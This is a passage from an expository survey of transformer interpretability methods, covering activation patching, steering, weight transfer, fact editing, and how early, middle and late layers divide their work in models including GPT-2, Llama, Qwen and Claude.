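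Meng and colleagues also restored a clean state at a token while holding that token's later MLP outputs at their corrupted values. Restoring states from the lowest layers then no longer brought back the answer, while restoring states from higher layers still worked nearly as well. The MLP blocks in between were evidently necessary. The researchers concluded that middle-layer MLPs recall facts about a subject, and that attention in later layers copies the result to the end of the prompt.

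### Measuring recovery

An increase of 8.7 points means little without knowing how much there was to recover. Researchers therefore often report the patched result as a fraction of the possible range:

recovery = (patched − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The floor is the score of the damaged run without a patch, and the ceiling is the score with the behaviour intact. Suppose a damaged model refuses 2 percent of harmful requests, the original refuses 94 percent, and the damaged model refuses 50 percent after a patch at some layer. Then

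recovery = (0.50 − 0.02) / (0.94 − 0.02) = 0.48 / 0.92 = 0.52

The patch restored about half of the lost refusals, but this doesn't mean that half of refusal is located in the patched layer. The fractions recovered at different layers need not add up to 1, because a clean state at one layer contains most of what a clean state at the next layer contains.

Recovery could also be high because almost any change to the damaged run restores refusal. Lee and colleagues tested this by patching in the original model's state from an unrelated harmless prompt, and the refusal rate stayed near its minimum.

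Another risk is that when researchers scan many sites, the best results may be due to luck. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) describes seven attempts to find where a misleading hint from an authority changes a model's answer. The tests compared recovery in cases where the hint had changed the answer with recovery in matched controls. An initial scan found promising sites, but their advantage over the controls disappeared when the researchers patched the selected sites and when they used new examples.

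### How much to patch

The meaning of a patch depends on how many token positions it covers. Causal tracing is informative only because it restores part of the state. Both runs use the same model, so if researchers restored the clean states at every position of one layer, the remaining layers would repeat the clean run, and recovery would be 1 whichever layer they chose.

Lee and colleagues replaced the whole state, at every position and for every generated token, but their two runs used different models. This is equivalent to running a hybrid model with the original model's layers up to the patch and the damaged model's layers above it. Moving the patch from layer 14 to layer 15 changes only which version of layer 15 processes the undamaged state. A jump in recovery between the two shows the effect of the damage to layer 15 when the layers below are intact and the layers above are damaged,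 not how much layer 15 matters in general.

Patching one site at a time can also miss effects that appear only when two sites are patched together, a problem Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026) analyse in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*. Suppose head B normally copies head A's value, so b = a, and both values are 0 in the clean run. Suppose also that the output includes the term a × (b − a). If researchers patch A alone, B copies the new value and the term is 0. If they patch B alone, a is still 0, so the term is again 0. They can detect the term only by patching both heads. For example, setting a = 1 and b = 3 makes it 2. Two explanations of the model that differ only by this term would therefore fit every single-site experiment equally well.

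Real connections are less exact than this, so such terms are usually hard to see rather than invisible. In 171 of 185 tests on GPT-2 small and two Qwen models, the interaction that Kadu and colleagues predicted showed up more than ten times as strongly, in mean square, when they patched both sites. Existing results may still hold, though. When Kadu and colleagues directly tested one connection in a well-known GPT-2 circuit, changing the first head altered the second head's effect by a median of only 2.6 percent.

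### How corruption and metric change the result

The location that patching identifies can depend on how researchers damage the run. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) repeated the fact-tracing experiment with two kinds of damage. In one version, they added noise to the subject, as Meng and colleagues had done. In the other, they replaced the subject with a similar one, such as the Colosseum for the Eiffel Tower, so that the damaged prompt was still a normal sentence. The MLP effects had a clear peak around layer 16 with noise, but the peak was barely noticeable with replaced subjects.

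Researchers suspect that adding noise pushes the model outside its normal range. In one test, GPT-2 small completed sentences like "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to". On clean prompts, the attention heads that copy the answer gave an average of 0.58 of their attention to the correct name. With noise added, they split their attention between the two names, at 0.26 and 0.21. Restoring the heads that normally guide them repaired the output almost completely when a name had been swapped, but only about halfway when noise had been added.

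The choice of score also affects which components a test detects. Two heads in this circuit make the correct name less likely. Measuring probability failed to reveal one of them, because the damaged run gave the correct name a probability of only 0.03, which could hardly fall further. Zhang and Nanda recommend the logit difference instead, for example the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome", which has no lower limit. It is also unaffected by any component that raises both logits equally.

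Patching several layers together can make a behaviour look more concentrated than it is. For facts in GPT-2 XL, the peak effect of restoring windows of three to ten MLP blocks at once was 1.4 to 1.75 times as high as the sum of the effects of restoring each block alone. This result holds for the window as a whole, but it does not show that the layer at the centre is responsible.

### Steering

In steering, researchers add a vector v to the residual stream while the model runs:

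h_l′ = h_l + αv

The number α sets the strength of the push along v. The vector v is often the difference between the average states for two sets of examples, or the direction that a probe uses. Researchers then measure how often the behaviour changes and whether anything else changes too. Success shows that a push along v at that layer is enough to produce the behaviour, but not that the unmodified model produces it this way.

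*Lagged Coupling* (2026) steers the model with probe directions to test the assumption that a direction good for reading a property is also good for changing it. If steering has no effect, that is evidence against the assumption for that direction, though another direction or a more elaborate intervention might still change the property.

*Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar, 2026) gives an example of a careful steering test. The researchers studied long calculations in which a model writes one wrong plus or minus sign and gets everything else right. In Llama-3.3-70B, they subtracted a "minus" direction from the residual stream at the point of the error. On integration problems, this flipped 13 of 14 wrong minus signs held back for testing. Random directions of matched size did not have this effect, nor did interventions at control layers.

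The same push also made correct answers wrong when they needed a minus, but left all 72 correct plus signs unchanged. The direction therefore controls which sign the model writes and carries no information about whether that sign is right.

The steering strength needed, α, varies between models and layers, and a small value may have no effect. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that corrections between neighbouring layers help explain why steering often needs extreme values of α, since the next layer may partly cancel the added vector. But extreme values may move the state outside its normal range, as ablation can.

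### Moving weights between models

Researchers can also copy some of one model's weights into another model with the same architecture, as *Localizing Safety Alignment* does for refusal, and then test the resulting hybrid on a set of prompts. The hybrid differs from the original recipient only in the copied weights, so any difference in their behaviour must come from those weights.

A successful transfer shows that the copied weights are enough to produce the behaviour in that recipient, with its other layers still contributing. A failed transfer may only mean that the copied weights depend on weights that were not copied. Copying several sets of weights together also may not produce the sum of their separate effects. In most of the searches for refusal, copying more blocks reduced refusal at some point.

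### Does finding a behaviour show where to change it?

Meng and colleagues followed their tracing experiments with an editing method called ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). It treats the second weight matrix W of an MLP block as a memory. If k is the block's internal vector for "Space Needle", ROME finds an output vector v that makes the model produce "Paris", then alters W so that Wk = v while disturbing other stored associations as little as possible. ROME worked well in the early-to-middle layers suggested by the averaged tracing results, which seemed to confirm that tracing had found where facts are stored.

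In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this connection on 652 facts that GPT-J, a 28-layer model, completed correctly. For each fact, they measured the tracing effect at nine layers, then used ROME to insert a false answer at each of those layers. The rewrite score was the rise in the false answer's probability, divided by the largest rise possible.

Layers with stronger tracing effects generally did not have higher rewrite scores, which suggests that tracing does not identify the best place to edit. The correlation between the two was slightly negative (−0.13) at layer 6, ROME's default for this model, and close to zero at most other layers. Many facts appeared to be stored outside the layers that ROME usually edits, but its edits still worked.

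The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 percent of the variation in rewrite scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8 percent. But ROME's average score was above 96 percent at every tested layer except the last. Much of the 94.7 percent probably reflects ROME's failure at the last layer, which left little variation for the tracing effect to explain.

The result also held for methods other than ROME. Hase and colleagues tried MEMIT, a related method that spreads an edit over several layers, and constrained fine-tuning of one or five layers. They also varied the goal: erasing a fact, strengthening it, making the model give the answer it had given under noise, or making it give the correct answer despite noise. Across all these combinations, the layer explained an average of 58.5 percent of the variation, which left more to explain, but tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points.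 The relationship was clearest when they fine-tuned the model to answer correctly despite noise, the goal that most resembles tracing. Even then, always editing an early-to-middle layer worked better than using the tracing results to choose one.

The proposed explanation is that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." An edit at one layer can override information that other layers add. On this view, the tracing results may correctly show where the model carries a fact without showing the best place to change the answer. The experiments used short English factual prompts and models with at most 6 billion parameters, so they could not establish whether the same is true of other behaviours.

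In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) questioned whether a successful edit shows where a behaviour is located. They used probes to choose 16 of the 1,024 attention heads in Alpaca-7B that seemed to represent truthfulness. Editing these heads with a standard steering vector improved the model's answers far more than editing random heads did. They then trained the best edit they could find for each set of heads. With these trained edits, random heads did as well as the chosen ones, and about as well as training all the heads. When they tried 24 random heads individually, five were just as effective, and none of the five had a high probe score. The chosen heads had looked special with the standard vectors partly because the same activation data was used to choose the heads and compute the vectors.

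Later work has found that the strength of the tracing effect at a layer sometimes, but not always, tracks how well editing that layer works. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studied models that fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. Across the layers of one such model, LLaDA, the correlation between tracing effect and editing success was 0.98. In a similar model, Dream, it was 0.33.

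Agarwal and colleagues found the same contrast for steering. In five models, the wrong sign was settled mostly in the last quarter of the layers, but steering flipped between 4 and 93 percent of errors, depending on the model and task. Steering had almost no effect in Phi-4, where the late location was especially clear. Phi-4's decision was spread over about 15 layers, and the wrong sign's logit was higher than the right sign's by a median of 17.8, so removing one direction was not enough to change the answer in most cases.

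Knowing where a behaviour is located can still be useful for training. Causal tests had picked out layers 24 to 31 of a Qwen model, and *Human Interventions as Labels* (2026) reports that training only those layers corrected an agent's failures almost as well as a broader fine-tune with more than four times as many trainable weights, with less loss of other abilities. Results in other model families were mixed, and two rules set in advance failed to predict where the approach would work.

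Trying weak steering first may be the best way to predict what stronger steering will do. *Predictive Memory Localization* (2026) compares several ways to forecast the effects of steering and found that the model's response to weak steering was the best predictor of its response to stronger steering. Measurements of where a fact was located added little to the forecast.

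## Do early, middle and late layers do different work?

When researchers repeat one measurement at every layer of a model, the result usually changes with depth. Broadly, the first layers join tokens into words, the middle layers hold more abstract information about the text, and the last layers use that information to predict the next token. Two papers divide the layers into named parts. Lad and colleagues, who ran the layer-deletion experiments described earlier, propose four stages based on evidence from small open models. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which introduced the Jacobian lens, reports three regions in Anthropic's Claude models.

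### The four-stage hypothesis

Lad and colleagues published their account in 2024 and revised it in 2025. The stages are:

1. Detokenization: early layers combine neighbouring tokens into words and names.
2. Feature engineering: the layers up to about the middle work out properties of the text, such as which sense of a word it uses.
3. Prediction ensembling: from about the middle onwards, many neurons together turn these properties into candidates for the next token.
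4. Residual sharpening: the last layers remove information that no longer helps and narrow the choice.

The revised version covers 16 models from five families (GPT-2, Pythia, Phi, Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5), with 12 to 48 layers and at most 6.9 billion parameters. The deletion and swapping tests used eight of them, four from GPT-2 and four from Pythia. Without retraining, the models still made 72 to 95 percent of their original top predictions after one layer was deleted or two neighbouring layers were swapped.

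The ends of the network were the exception. Deleting or swapping the first layer ruined every model's predictions. The damaged models spread their probability over a great many tokens rather than concentrating it on one. Swapping the last two layers had a similar effect in some models, though GPT-2's predictions mostly stayed the same.

These results distinguish the layers at either end from those in the middle, but they don't distinguish four stages, because feature engineering and prediction ensembling both fall in the range where deleting a layer does little harm. If layers 20 and 21 can also be swapped with little harm, layer 21 can't depend on layer 20 finishing its work first. Each stage would therefore have to be a long run of layers doing similar work in no strict order.

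Lad and colleagues looked for such runs with centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares two layers without assuming that they use the same coordinates. At each layer, it measures how similar the model's states are for every pair of texts. If K and L are the resulting tables for two layers, then

CKA = HSIC(K, L) / √(HSIC(K, K) × HSIC(L, L))

where HSIC measures how strongly two tables vary together. The score is high when both layers treat the same texts as alike. In GPT-2 XL and Pythia 2.8B, the layers formed blocks, with high scores inside a block and lower scores between blocks. The case for what each block does rests on other measurements.

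### How tokens become words

A tokenizer may split "Libertarian" into "Liber" and "tarian", but later layers need a representation of the whole word. Attention in the early layers seems suited to building one. In the models that Lad and colleagues studied, early attention heads gave much of their weight to the few tokens just before the current one, and this tendency weakened with depth. In one layer 2 head of Pythia 2.8B, the last token of a multi-token word such as "circumnavigate" attended most strongly to the word's first token. This did not happen when the same number of tokens did not form a word.

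In GPT-2, part of this preference is visible in the weights alone. Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, took apart the attention scores of the first layer. The input at position i is the sum of a vector e_i for the token and a vector p_i for its position. A head's score for attending from position i to an earlier position j is therefore

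score(i, j) = (e_i W e_j + p_i W p_j + p_i W e_j + e_i W p_j) / (σ_i σ_j) + terms that depend only on j

W combines the head's query and key weights, and the σ factors come from normalisation. The numerator e_i W e_j depends only on the two tokens, so the researchers could compute it for any pair in the vocabulary without running the model. For "iens", the highest-scoring partner in two of the heads was "sap", as in "sapiens". For "Jackson", one head gave high scores to "Peter", "Jesse" and "Michael". The terms that contain only positions give nearby tokens a higher score. Together, the token and position terms direct attention to tokens that are both close and related. But only some heads work this way. When the researchers used the token scores to pick out real word pairs, the average AUROC was 0.88 for the best of the twelve heads and 0.29 for the worst.

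In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter (2026) tested how models process split words. They took English words that a model's tokenizer keeps whole and fed them in as pieces, so that "poor" became "po" and "or". They then measured the cosine similarity between the state at the last piece and the state for the intact word, both at the model's second-to-last layer. They call this similarity "canonicity".

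In Llama 2-7B, "po" + "or" had a canonicity of 0.91, but "err" + "or" had only 0.48. Low canonicity affects the model's predictions. When "advanced" was split into "advance" + "d", the model predicted "raft" and "iet" as continuations, as if the "d" had begun "draft" or "diet". In the fifth of splits with the highest canonicity, the model's top next-token prediction was the same as for the intact word 78 percent of the time, compared with 24 percent in the lowest fifth.

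Busigin and Pinter used pairs of words to separate the effect of attention from that of the MLP. "Poor" and "error" both end in the piece "or", so any difference at that piece must come from what attention brings over from the piece before. The researchers ran both words and patched the attention output at "or" from the successful "poor" run into the "error" run. Over 6,409 such pairs, patching the attention output of layer 1 (the model's second layer, because the paper counts from zero) moved the state at the shared piece 53 percent of the way to its representation in the successful run, more than patching any other single component did.

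"Folder" and "food" start with the same piece, "fo", so attention brings over nearly the same information in both. Here, patching layer 1's attention output closed only 1 percent of the gap, while patching its MLP output closed 53 percent. In this model, therefore, attention passes on a signal about the earlier piece, and the MLP combines it with the last piece.

Three attention heads carried most of the effect, but their output was only weakly aligned with the embedding of the intact word, with an average cosine similarity of 0.053. Most of the word's assembly happens in the MLP. As the researchers scaled the MLP's output from zero to its normal strength, canonicity rose steadily from 0.78 to 0.95. They take this gradual rise as evidence against the idea that the MLP looks up a stored word when it finds a match.

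The researchers ran a control experiment to check that layer 1 does more here than move information between tokens as usual. They applied the attention patch to sequences such as "the cat" and "a cat", where the model has no word pieces to join. The patch closed 6 percent of the gap, compared with 51 percent for split words on the same measure.

Words split into more pieces take more layers to process. The researchers patched the whole state at a word's last piece and looked for the layer by which this closed 80 percent of the gap. That was layer 2 for two-piece words and layer 6 for six-piece words, which is still only 19 percent of the way through the network. Pieces in the middle of a word pass information about the first piece along to the last.

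All twelve models, from eight families, first moved information with attention and then combined it with MLPs, within the first 6 to 30 percent of their layers. The six models with rotary position encoding, which makes attention depend on the distance between tokens, took one to five layers for words split into two tokens. The five that, like GPT-2, learn a separate vector for each position took five to ten. In GPT-2 XL, the state after layer 1 closed only 2 percent of the gap, compared with about 60 percent in Llama 2-7B. GPT-2's first layer may attend to the right tokens, as Kamoda and colleagues found, but the finished word takes several more layers to appear.

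Busigin and Pinter suggest that a head that can measure distance directly finds the previous token in one step, while the other models must first compute which token is adjacent, but they did not test this explanation. Their method needs an intact version of each word for comparison, so they could not study the rare words and names that a tokenizer always splits, where detokenization matters most.

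The collapse after deleting the first layer is good evidence that the layer is special, but weak evidence that it builds words. In the Llama model, no information from the earlier piece of a word had reached the last piece before layer 1, so layer 0 was not yet joining the pieces. Lad and colleagues treat the first layer as an extension of the embedding, and suggest that without it the later layers receive states unlike any that occurred in training.

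### From meaning to prediction

For the second stage, Lad and colleagues trained a probe at each layer to decide whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences. "Bank", for instance, has different meanings in "the river bank" and "the robbed bank". The probes' accuracy rose through the early layers, peaked in the middle and then fell.

Meanwhile, the logit lens showed little sign of a settled prediction. The entropy of its readout stayed high through the early and middle layers and began to fall steadily at about the halfway point. Lad and colleagues conclude that the model computes features of the text before using them to choose a token. The probe result supports the presence of these features, but the high early entropy is harder to interpret because the logit lens is unreliable in early layers.

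The evidence for the last two stages comes mainly from the weights of individual neurons. When an MLP neuron is active, it adds a multiple of a fixed vector w_out to the residual stream. Multiplying that vector by the unembedding matrix, W_U w_out, gives the neuron's direct effect on the logit of every token. Most neurons slightly change the logits of many tokens, but a few strongly affect a small set of tokens and barely affect the rest. The effects of these few neurons have high kurtosis, a measure of how far extreme values stand out.

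Lad and colleagues call a neuron a prediction neuron if its extreme effects on the logits are positive, and a suppression neuron if they are negative. For example, a neuron that adds 3 to the logits of ten verbs ending in "-ing" and roughly nothing to those of 50,000 other tokens is a prediction neuron. If it subtracted 3 instead, it would be a suppression neuron.

Prediction neurons begin to appear around the middle of the network and are most common at about 85 percent of its depth. The logit lens readout also approaches the final prediction faster as prediction neurons become more common. In roughly the last tenth of the layers, the number of prediction neurons drops and suppression neurons outnumber them, but the readout continues to approach the final prediction, sometimes faster than before. This shift from prediction to suppression neurons is the main reason for treating sharpening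 as a separate stage.

The number of these neurons varies widely between model families. In the best-performing Phi models, nearly 15 percent of the neurons in a layer are prediction neurons and 25 percent are suppression neurons, several times the density in GPT-2 or Pythia. The counts are therefore better for comparing layers within a model than for comparing models. They also come from the weights, so they show how a neuron would affect the output when active, but not how often it is active.

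Ensembling is the idea that many such neurons contribute to one prediction. To test this, Lad and colleagues gave GPT-2 XL passages of 24 tokens and tried to tell from 32 of its neurons whether the next token would end in "-ing". Some single suppression neurons predicted this about as well as the model. Groups of neurons did better than any single one and sometimes better than the model. This shows that the neurons carry information that is useful in combination. But a trained probe combined them, and the model may combine them differently or ignore some.

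In a more direct test of sharpening, researchers chose blocks of five layers and ran each layer in the block twice before moving on to the next. Repeating a block in the second half of the network narrowed the final prediction, lowering its entropy, and repeating one at 80 to 90 percent of the depth also improved scores on standard tests. Lower entropy by itself means only that the model is more confident, so separate evidence is needed to show how this narrowing affects answers that earlier layers favoured.

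Lad and colleagues caution that the boundaries between stages "are approximate" and that one layer may contribute to several stages. The curves are also averages over many tokens, so an individual token may follow a different pattern. For example, a model could reach its final prediction of "York" after "New" in a much earlier layer than its final answer to a sum.

### Three regions in Claude

The Jacobian-lens paper numbers layers from 0 to 100 regardless of how many the model has, so L38 is 38 percent of the way through the network. It reports results for 25 evenly spaced layers, and most of the results are for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Gurnee and colleagues call the layers before about L38 "sensory", those from about L38 to L92 the "workspace", and the rest "motor".

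The names come from global workspace theory, an account of human consciousness in which many specialised brain processes share a small store of information. In the model, the store would be a set of concepts that the lens can translate into words and many later components can use. The researchers do not claim that Claude has conscious experience.

The lens's direction for each token, called a J-lens vector, changes from layer to layer. Gurnee and colleagues used CKA to compare the sets of vectors at different layers. The layers fell into an early block covering roughly the first third, a long middle block and a short late block.

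Several other measurements changed at about the same depths:

- Next-token accuracy: the lens's top words almost never matched the model's next token in the early layers. They matched it slowly more often through the workspace, and then much more often in the last few layers.
- Persistence: in the workspace, the top word at one token was often still on top a few tokens later. In the early layers this happened about as often as chance would predict, and in the last layers it became rarer again.
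- Focus: early readouts looked close to random. From about a third of the way through, they concentrated on a few words, and this concentration weakened again near the end.

Persistence is the most informative of these because it suggests that the workspace holds information that stays the same across many positions, such as the topic of a paragraph, rather than information that changes at every position, such as the next token.

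The researchers also estimated how many J-lens vectors are active at once. They rebuilt each state by adding J-lens vectors one at a time, and stopped when another vector improved the match no more than a random direction would. The typical count was near zero in the first third of the network and about 25 in the workspace. Those 25 or so vectors accounted for less than 10 percent of the variance in the states, after subtracting what random directions could explain.

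Twenty-five vectors represent fewer than 25 separate ideas. When Claude read a list of unrelated words, the lens detected only about six of them at any one point across all the workspace layers, and one or two within a single layer. When all 80 words in the list belonged to one category, such as animals, the lens detected nearly all of them after Claude had read only the first few. The vectors for many animals together seem to represent the idea "animals".

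If so little of the state lies along these vectors, the middle layers must also do a lot of work that doesn't use them. Gurnee and colleagues showed this with passages in Spanish. They swapped the J-lens vector for "Spanish" with the one for "French" and asked Claude to name a famous author in the passage's language. The answer changed from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But when they asked Claude to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. Information about the language was reaching the output by a route that didn't involve the workspace vectors.

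Layers within the workspace also differ. In one experiment, a sentence about croissants and the Louvre implied France without naming it, and Claude had to name either the country described or a different one. Removing the "France" vector in layers L38 to L54 barely affected Claude's ability to name France when asked to, but made Claude about five times as likely to name France when it was supposed to avoid it. Removing the vector in layers L75 to L92 made Claude less likely to say "France" in either task. The early part of the workspace seems to help Claude hold back an answer, and the late part seems to help it produce one.

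Arithmetic also shows order within the region. Claude Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 in a single step, without writing anything down. The intermediate result 21 reached the top of the readout at around L71, 42 followed about eight layers later, and the answer, 49, reached the top only in the final layers. Activation patching showed that the model depended on these values at the same depths.

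The exact boundaries, L38 and L92, are uncertain. Gurnee and colleagues found more gradual transitions in some models, and sampling only 25 layers makes any change look more abrupt. They also chose the end of the workspace after looking at the data, without an independent definition of where the model stops preparing an answer and starts producing it. All the measurements used to draw the boundaries depend on the lens, which may fail to read the early layers.

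### A word halfway between two countries

To check the early boundary without the lens, Gurnee and colleagues gave the model a word that was a mixture of two words. They took sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit" and filled the last position with a blend of the embeddings of two countries, A and B:

blend = (1 − α) e_B + α e_A

At α = 0 the input is simply country B, and at α = 1 it is country A. The experiment used 16 pairs of countries in 40 sentences, with α moving in steps from 0 to 1. At each layer, the researchers measured how far the state had moved along the line from its pure-B value to its pure-A value. With h(α) for the state at a given blend, this is

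share(α) = (h(α) − h(0)) · (h(1) − h(0)) / |h(1) − h(0)|²

The share is 0 for pure B and 1 for pure A. If a layer passes the mixture on unchanged, a blend with α = 0.4 has a share of about 0.4. If the model has resolved the blend to one country, the share is close to 0 or 1.

In the early layers, the share rose smoothly with α. From about layer 38 onward, it stayed near 0 until α reached a threshold, then jumped to near 1.

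An average near 0.5 at the threshold could mean that the model represents a mixture in every sentence, or that it represents A in half of them and B in the other half. To tell which, the researchers looked at individual sentences, using the most ambiguous blend for each pair. In the early layers, most shares were close to 0.5. In deeper layers, they clustered near 0 and 1, which means that the model represented a single country in most sentences.

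The change was spread over about a fifth of the network. Gurnee and colleagues measured how much α had to increase for the share to go from 10 to 90 percent. This width shrank steeply between about L21 and L42, so L38 is near the end of the transition. The part of the state that lies along J-lens vectors settled somewhat earlier than the rest. Halfway through the network, its values had already split into two clear groups, while the rest still had many values near 0.5.

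This experiment is the best evidence that the early boundary is a property of the model and not just of the lens, because the basic measurement uses only the model's own states. It does not show that the layers before L38 hold nothing Claude could put into words. It also does not show that a special mechanism makes the choice at that depth, because many small non-linear steps in sequence could also turn a gradual input into an abrupt output. The experiment covered only country names, and it used blended embeddings, which the model never receives from real text.

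### Where the two schemes agree

The schemes agree most about the end of the network. Lad and colleagues find that prediction neurons give way to suppression neurons in about the last 10 percent of the layers, and the motor region starts at about L92. In both accounts, the final layers work mainly on the next token, and more general information about the text fades or becomes harder to read.

The two accounts are also compatible in the early layers, but their boundaries fall in different places. The models that Busigin and Pinter studied finished joining two-piece words within the first 6 to 30 percent of their layers, so detokenization would finish before the sensory region ends. In Llama 2-7B, a region ending at 38 percent would extend to about layer 12, while the model assembles even six-piece words by layer 6. The four-stage account assigns the layers in between to feature engineering,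 since probes for word meaning already improve in the early layers. The Jacobian lens finds almost nothing there, but the findings are compatible because a probe can detect information that the lens cannot translate into words.

The schemes differ most in the middle layers. Lad and colleagues place a transition at about the halfway point, where the logit lens begins to converge on the final prediction. The three-region scheme has no boundary there. Its workspace covers the later part of feature engineering, all or nearly all of prediction ensembling, and perhaps the start of sharpening.

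Part of this difference comes from how the papers measure layers. Lad and colleagues track the next token, which the Jacobian lens was not designed to predict, so the lens may miss a shift towards predicting the next token halfway through the layers. Conversely, entropy and neuron counts could not reveal a concept that stays active over a whole paragraph. The papers also have no model in common, so some of the mismatch could come from a real difference between Claude and the small open models.

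The labels "feature engineering" and "workspace" therefore describe different properties of overlapping layers, and a single layer could have both. For example, it could improve the model's representation of a word's meaning while also holding a topic that later layers can use. Evidence from other models and tasks helps show whether the stages generally occur in the same order.

### What the middle layers share across words and languages

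Research on multilingual models supports the idea that the middle layers are less tied to the exact words of the input and output. Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude, in Chinese, for the opposite of 小 ("small"). Claude answered 大 ("big"), but at intermediate layers the lens showed the English words "big" and "bigger" as well as the Chinese answer. When the researchers replaced the vectors for these English words with those for "long" and "longer", the answer changed to 长 ("long"), which shows that the English vectors helped produce the Chinese answer.

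Gurnee and colleagues present this as consistent with earlier work by Wendler and colleagues, who found that a model's intermediate states were close to English when decoded, even while it processed text in other languages. That result doesn't necessarily mean the model translates everything into English. A lens can only map each state to tokens in the vocabulary, and a representation shared by many languages could appear as an English word because English is so common in the training data.

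In *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) used made-up patterns to look for the same kind of abstraction. They gave models sequences such as "cat dog dog cat" and "oil pig pig oil", which both follow the rule ABBA but share no words. At each layer, they trained a probe to identify the rule from sequences in one vocabulary and tested it on the other. The probe read only what the layer had added to the stream, h_(l+1) − h_l, not the accumulated state.

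The rule probes worked best on the middle layers, where a probe for the identity of the visible word did worse. Since the two vocabularies don't overlap, the rule probes could not have succeeded by recognising particular words. They also read each layer's own contribution, so they give better evidence of where the model computes the rule than ordinary probes would, although a layer may also repeat or strengthen information from earlier layers.

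Zhang and colleagues also scored attention heads by how their activity varied together as the model solved maths problems, mainly in Qwen3. Some heads appeared to combine information from several sources, and others to preserve information already available. In Qwen3-8B, the combining heads were most common in the middle layers and the preserving heads in the early and late layers. The location depended partly on the method. When the researchers scored only the MLP blocks, the signs of combination increased more gradually and peaked in later layers.

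In Gemma 3 12B, removing the combining heads lowered accuracy on reasoning problems more than removing random heads did, and removing the preserving heads did the least harm. This need not conflict with the deletion experiments, in which the middle layers seemed the most dispensable, because Lad and colleagues removed one layer at a time and tested mainly on ordinary text, along with a few benchmarks that do not require long calculations. When Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten most active J-lens vectors at each token over a wide band of Claude's layers, most next-word predictions on ordinary text stayed the same, but accuracy on questions with an unstated intermediate step fell to nearly zero.

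## Does the same division hold across models, tasks and training?

Researchers found the four stages in small open models and the three regions in Claude. Others have made similar measurements on larger models, on harder tasks, and on the same model before and after post-training. The two halves of a network usually differ, but where the change occurs, and sometimes the order of events, depends on the model and the method.

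### Do later layers build on earlier ones?

One reason to give a model many layers is that it could solve a problem in steps, with each layer using the results of earlier layers. Csordás, Manning and Potts looked for signs of this in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, mainly by running the 80-layer Llama 3.1 70B on GSM8K maths problems.

They first divided the length of each layer's contribution by the length of the stream. This ratio held steady through the first half of the network, fell sharply near the middle, and rose again only in the last few layers. Some decline is unavoidable because the stream grows. If every layer added a vector of length 1 at right angles to everything before it, the stream would have length √l after l layers, and the ratio would be 1/√20 = 0.22 at layer 20 and 1/√60 = 0.13 at layer 60. That decline is smooth, so growth alone does not explain the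 sharp fall near the middle.

The direction of the layers' contributions changed at about the same depth. Through most of the first half, they pointed partly against the existing residual stream, which suggests that layers were removing information. In the second half, they pointed partly in the same direction as the stream, strengthening what was already there.

The researchers then skipped one layer at a time and measured how much each later layer's contribution changed. Skipping a layer in the second half changed later contributions much less than skipping one in the first half, even though it affected the current prediction just as strongly. When they skipped layers only at earlier tokens and measured the effects at later ones, most of the second half had almost no influence. The logit lens also began to converge on the final prediction at about the model's midpoint. Csordás and colleagues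 conclude that the second half mainly refines the probabilities for the current token and computes little that the model uses again.

Harder problems didn't appear to use more layers either. If e_l is the effect of skipping layer l on later tokens, the average depth of the important layers is

depth score = Σ l × e_l / Σ e_l

This score did not rise with the difficulty of competition maths problems, or with the number of steps in multi-step factual questions.

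The arithmetic experiment on Claude suggests the opposite, since the answer depended on intermediate results that appeared one after another in the second half of the network. Claude is a different and more capable model, so the two results need not conflict. The methods also differ in sensitivity, because Csordás and colleagues measured changes in a layer's whole contribution, which could hide a chain of small, specific signals like those the Jacobian lens detects.

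To find out what extra layers add, the researchers trained linear maps from every layer of the 28-layer Qwen2.5 1.5B to every layer of the 48-layer 14B version. Layers at the same relative depth matched best, so layer 14 of the small model corresponded to roughly layer 24 of the large one. This suggests that the larger model spreads similar work over more layers, though they tested only one pair. Extra depth still seems to help, since deeper models scored higher on benchmarks in a comparison of 132 base models, even after the researchers controlled for width.

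### Llama and Qwen

The contrast between the halves was weaker in Qwen 3. In the 8B and 14B versions, late layers contributed more steadily than in Llama, and information from earlier tokens stayed relevant for longer.

Qwen 3 32B was the exception among the models tested. It used all its layers, and its early layers mattered less than its late ones. Up to about layer 40 of 64, layers seemed to collect information without building on what earlier layers had computed at previous tokens. A single layer then moved much of this information to later tokens. An intervention 55 percent of the way through Qwen would come before most of that transfer, while the same relative depth in Llama 70B is past the transition.

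The division into halves seems to depend on a model's architecture and training objective. Csordás and colleagues trained small models from scratch on maths problems. One of these, MoEUT, is a transformer that reuses the same weights at different depths, and it used more of its depth than a standard transformer did. Standard transformers also used more layers when they were not trained to predict the wording of the question. These comparisons rest on a handful of examples.

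The choice of measure can move the boundary more than a change of model. Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, located the start of refinement in three ways: where contributions begin to point along the stream, where the logit lens prediction is halfway to the final prediction, and where the top five tokens of those two predictions begin to overlap substantially. For Qwen2.5-14B on HellaSwag, a test of everyday text completion, the three methods gave 58, 85 and 96 percent of the model's depth.

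The first method gave results between 56 and 69 percent on HellaSwag for all twelve models, which ranged from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. Models trained to write long chains of reasoning showed no consistent increase, so their better answers probably come from writing more tokens rather than using more layers per token. Hu and colleagues warn that the logit-lens measures are unstable. In one small reasoning model, the second method put the boundary at layer 1 for school maths and layer 24 for competition maths.

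### Layer pruning

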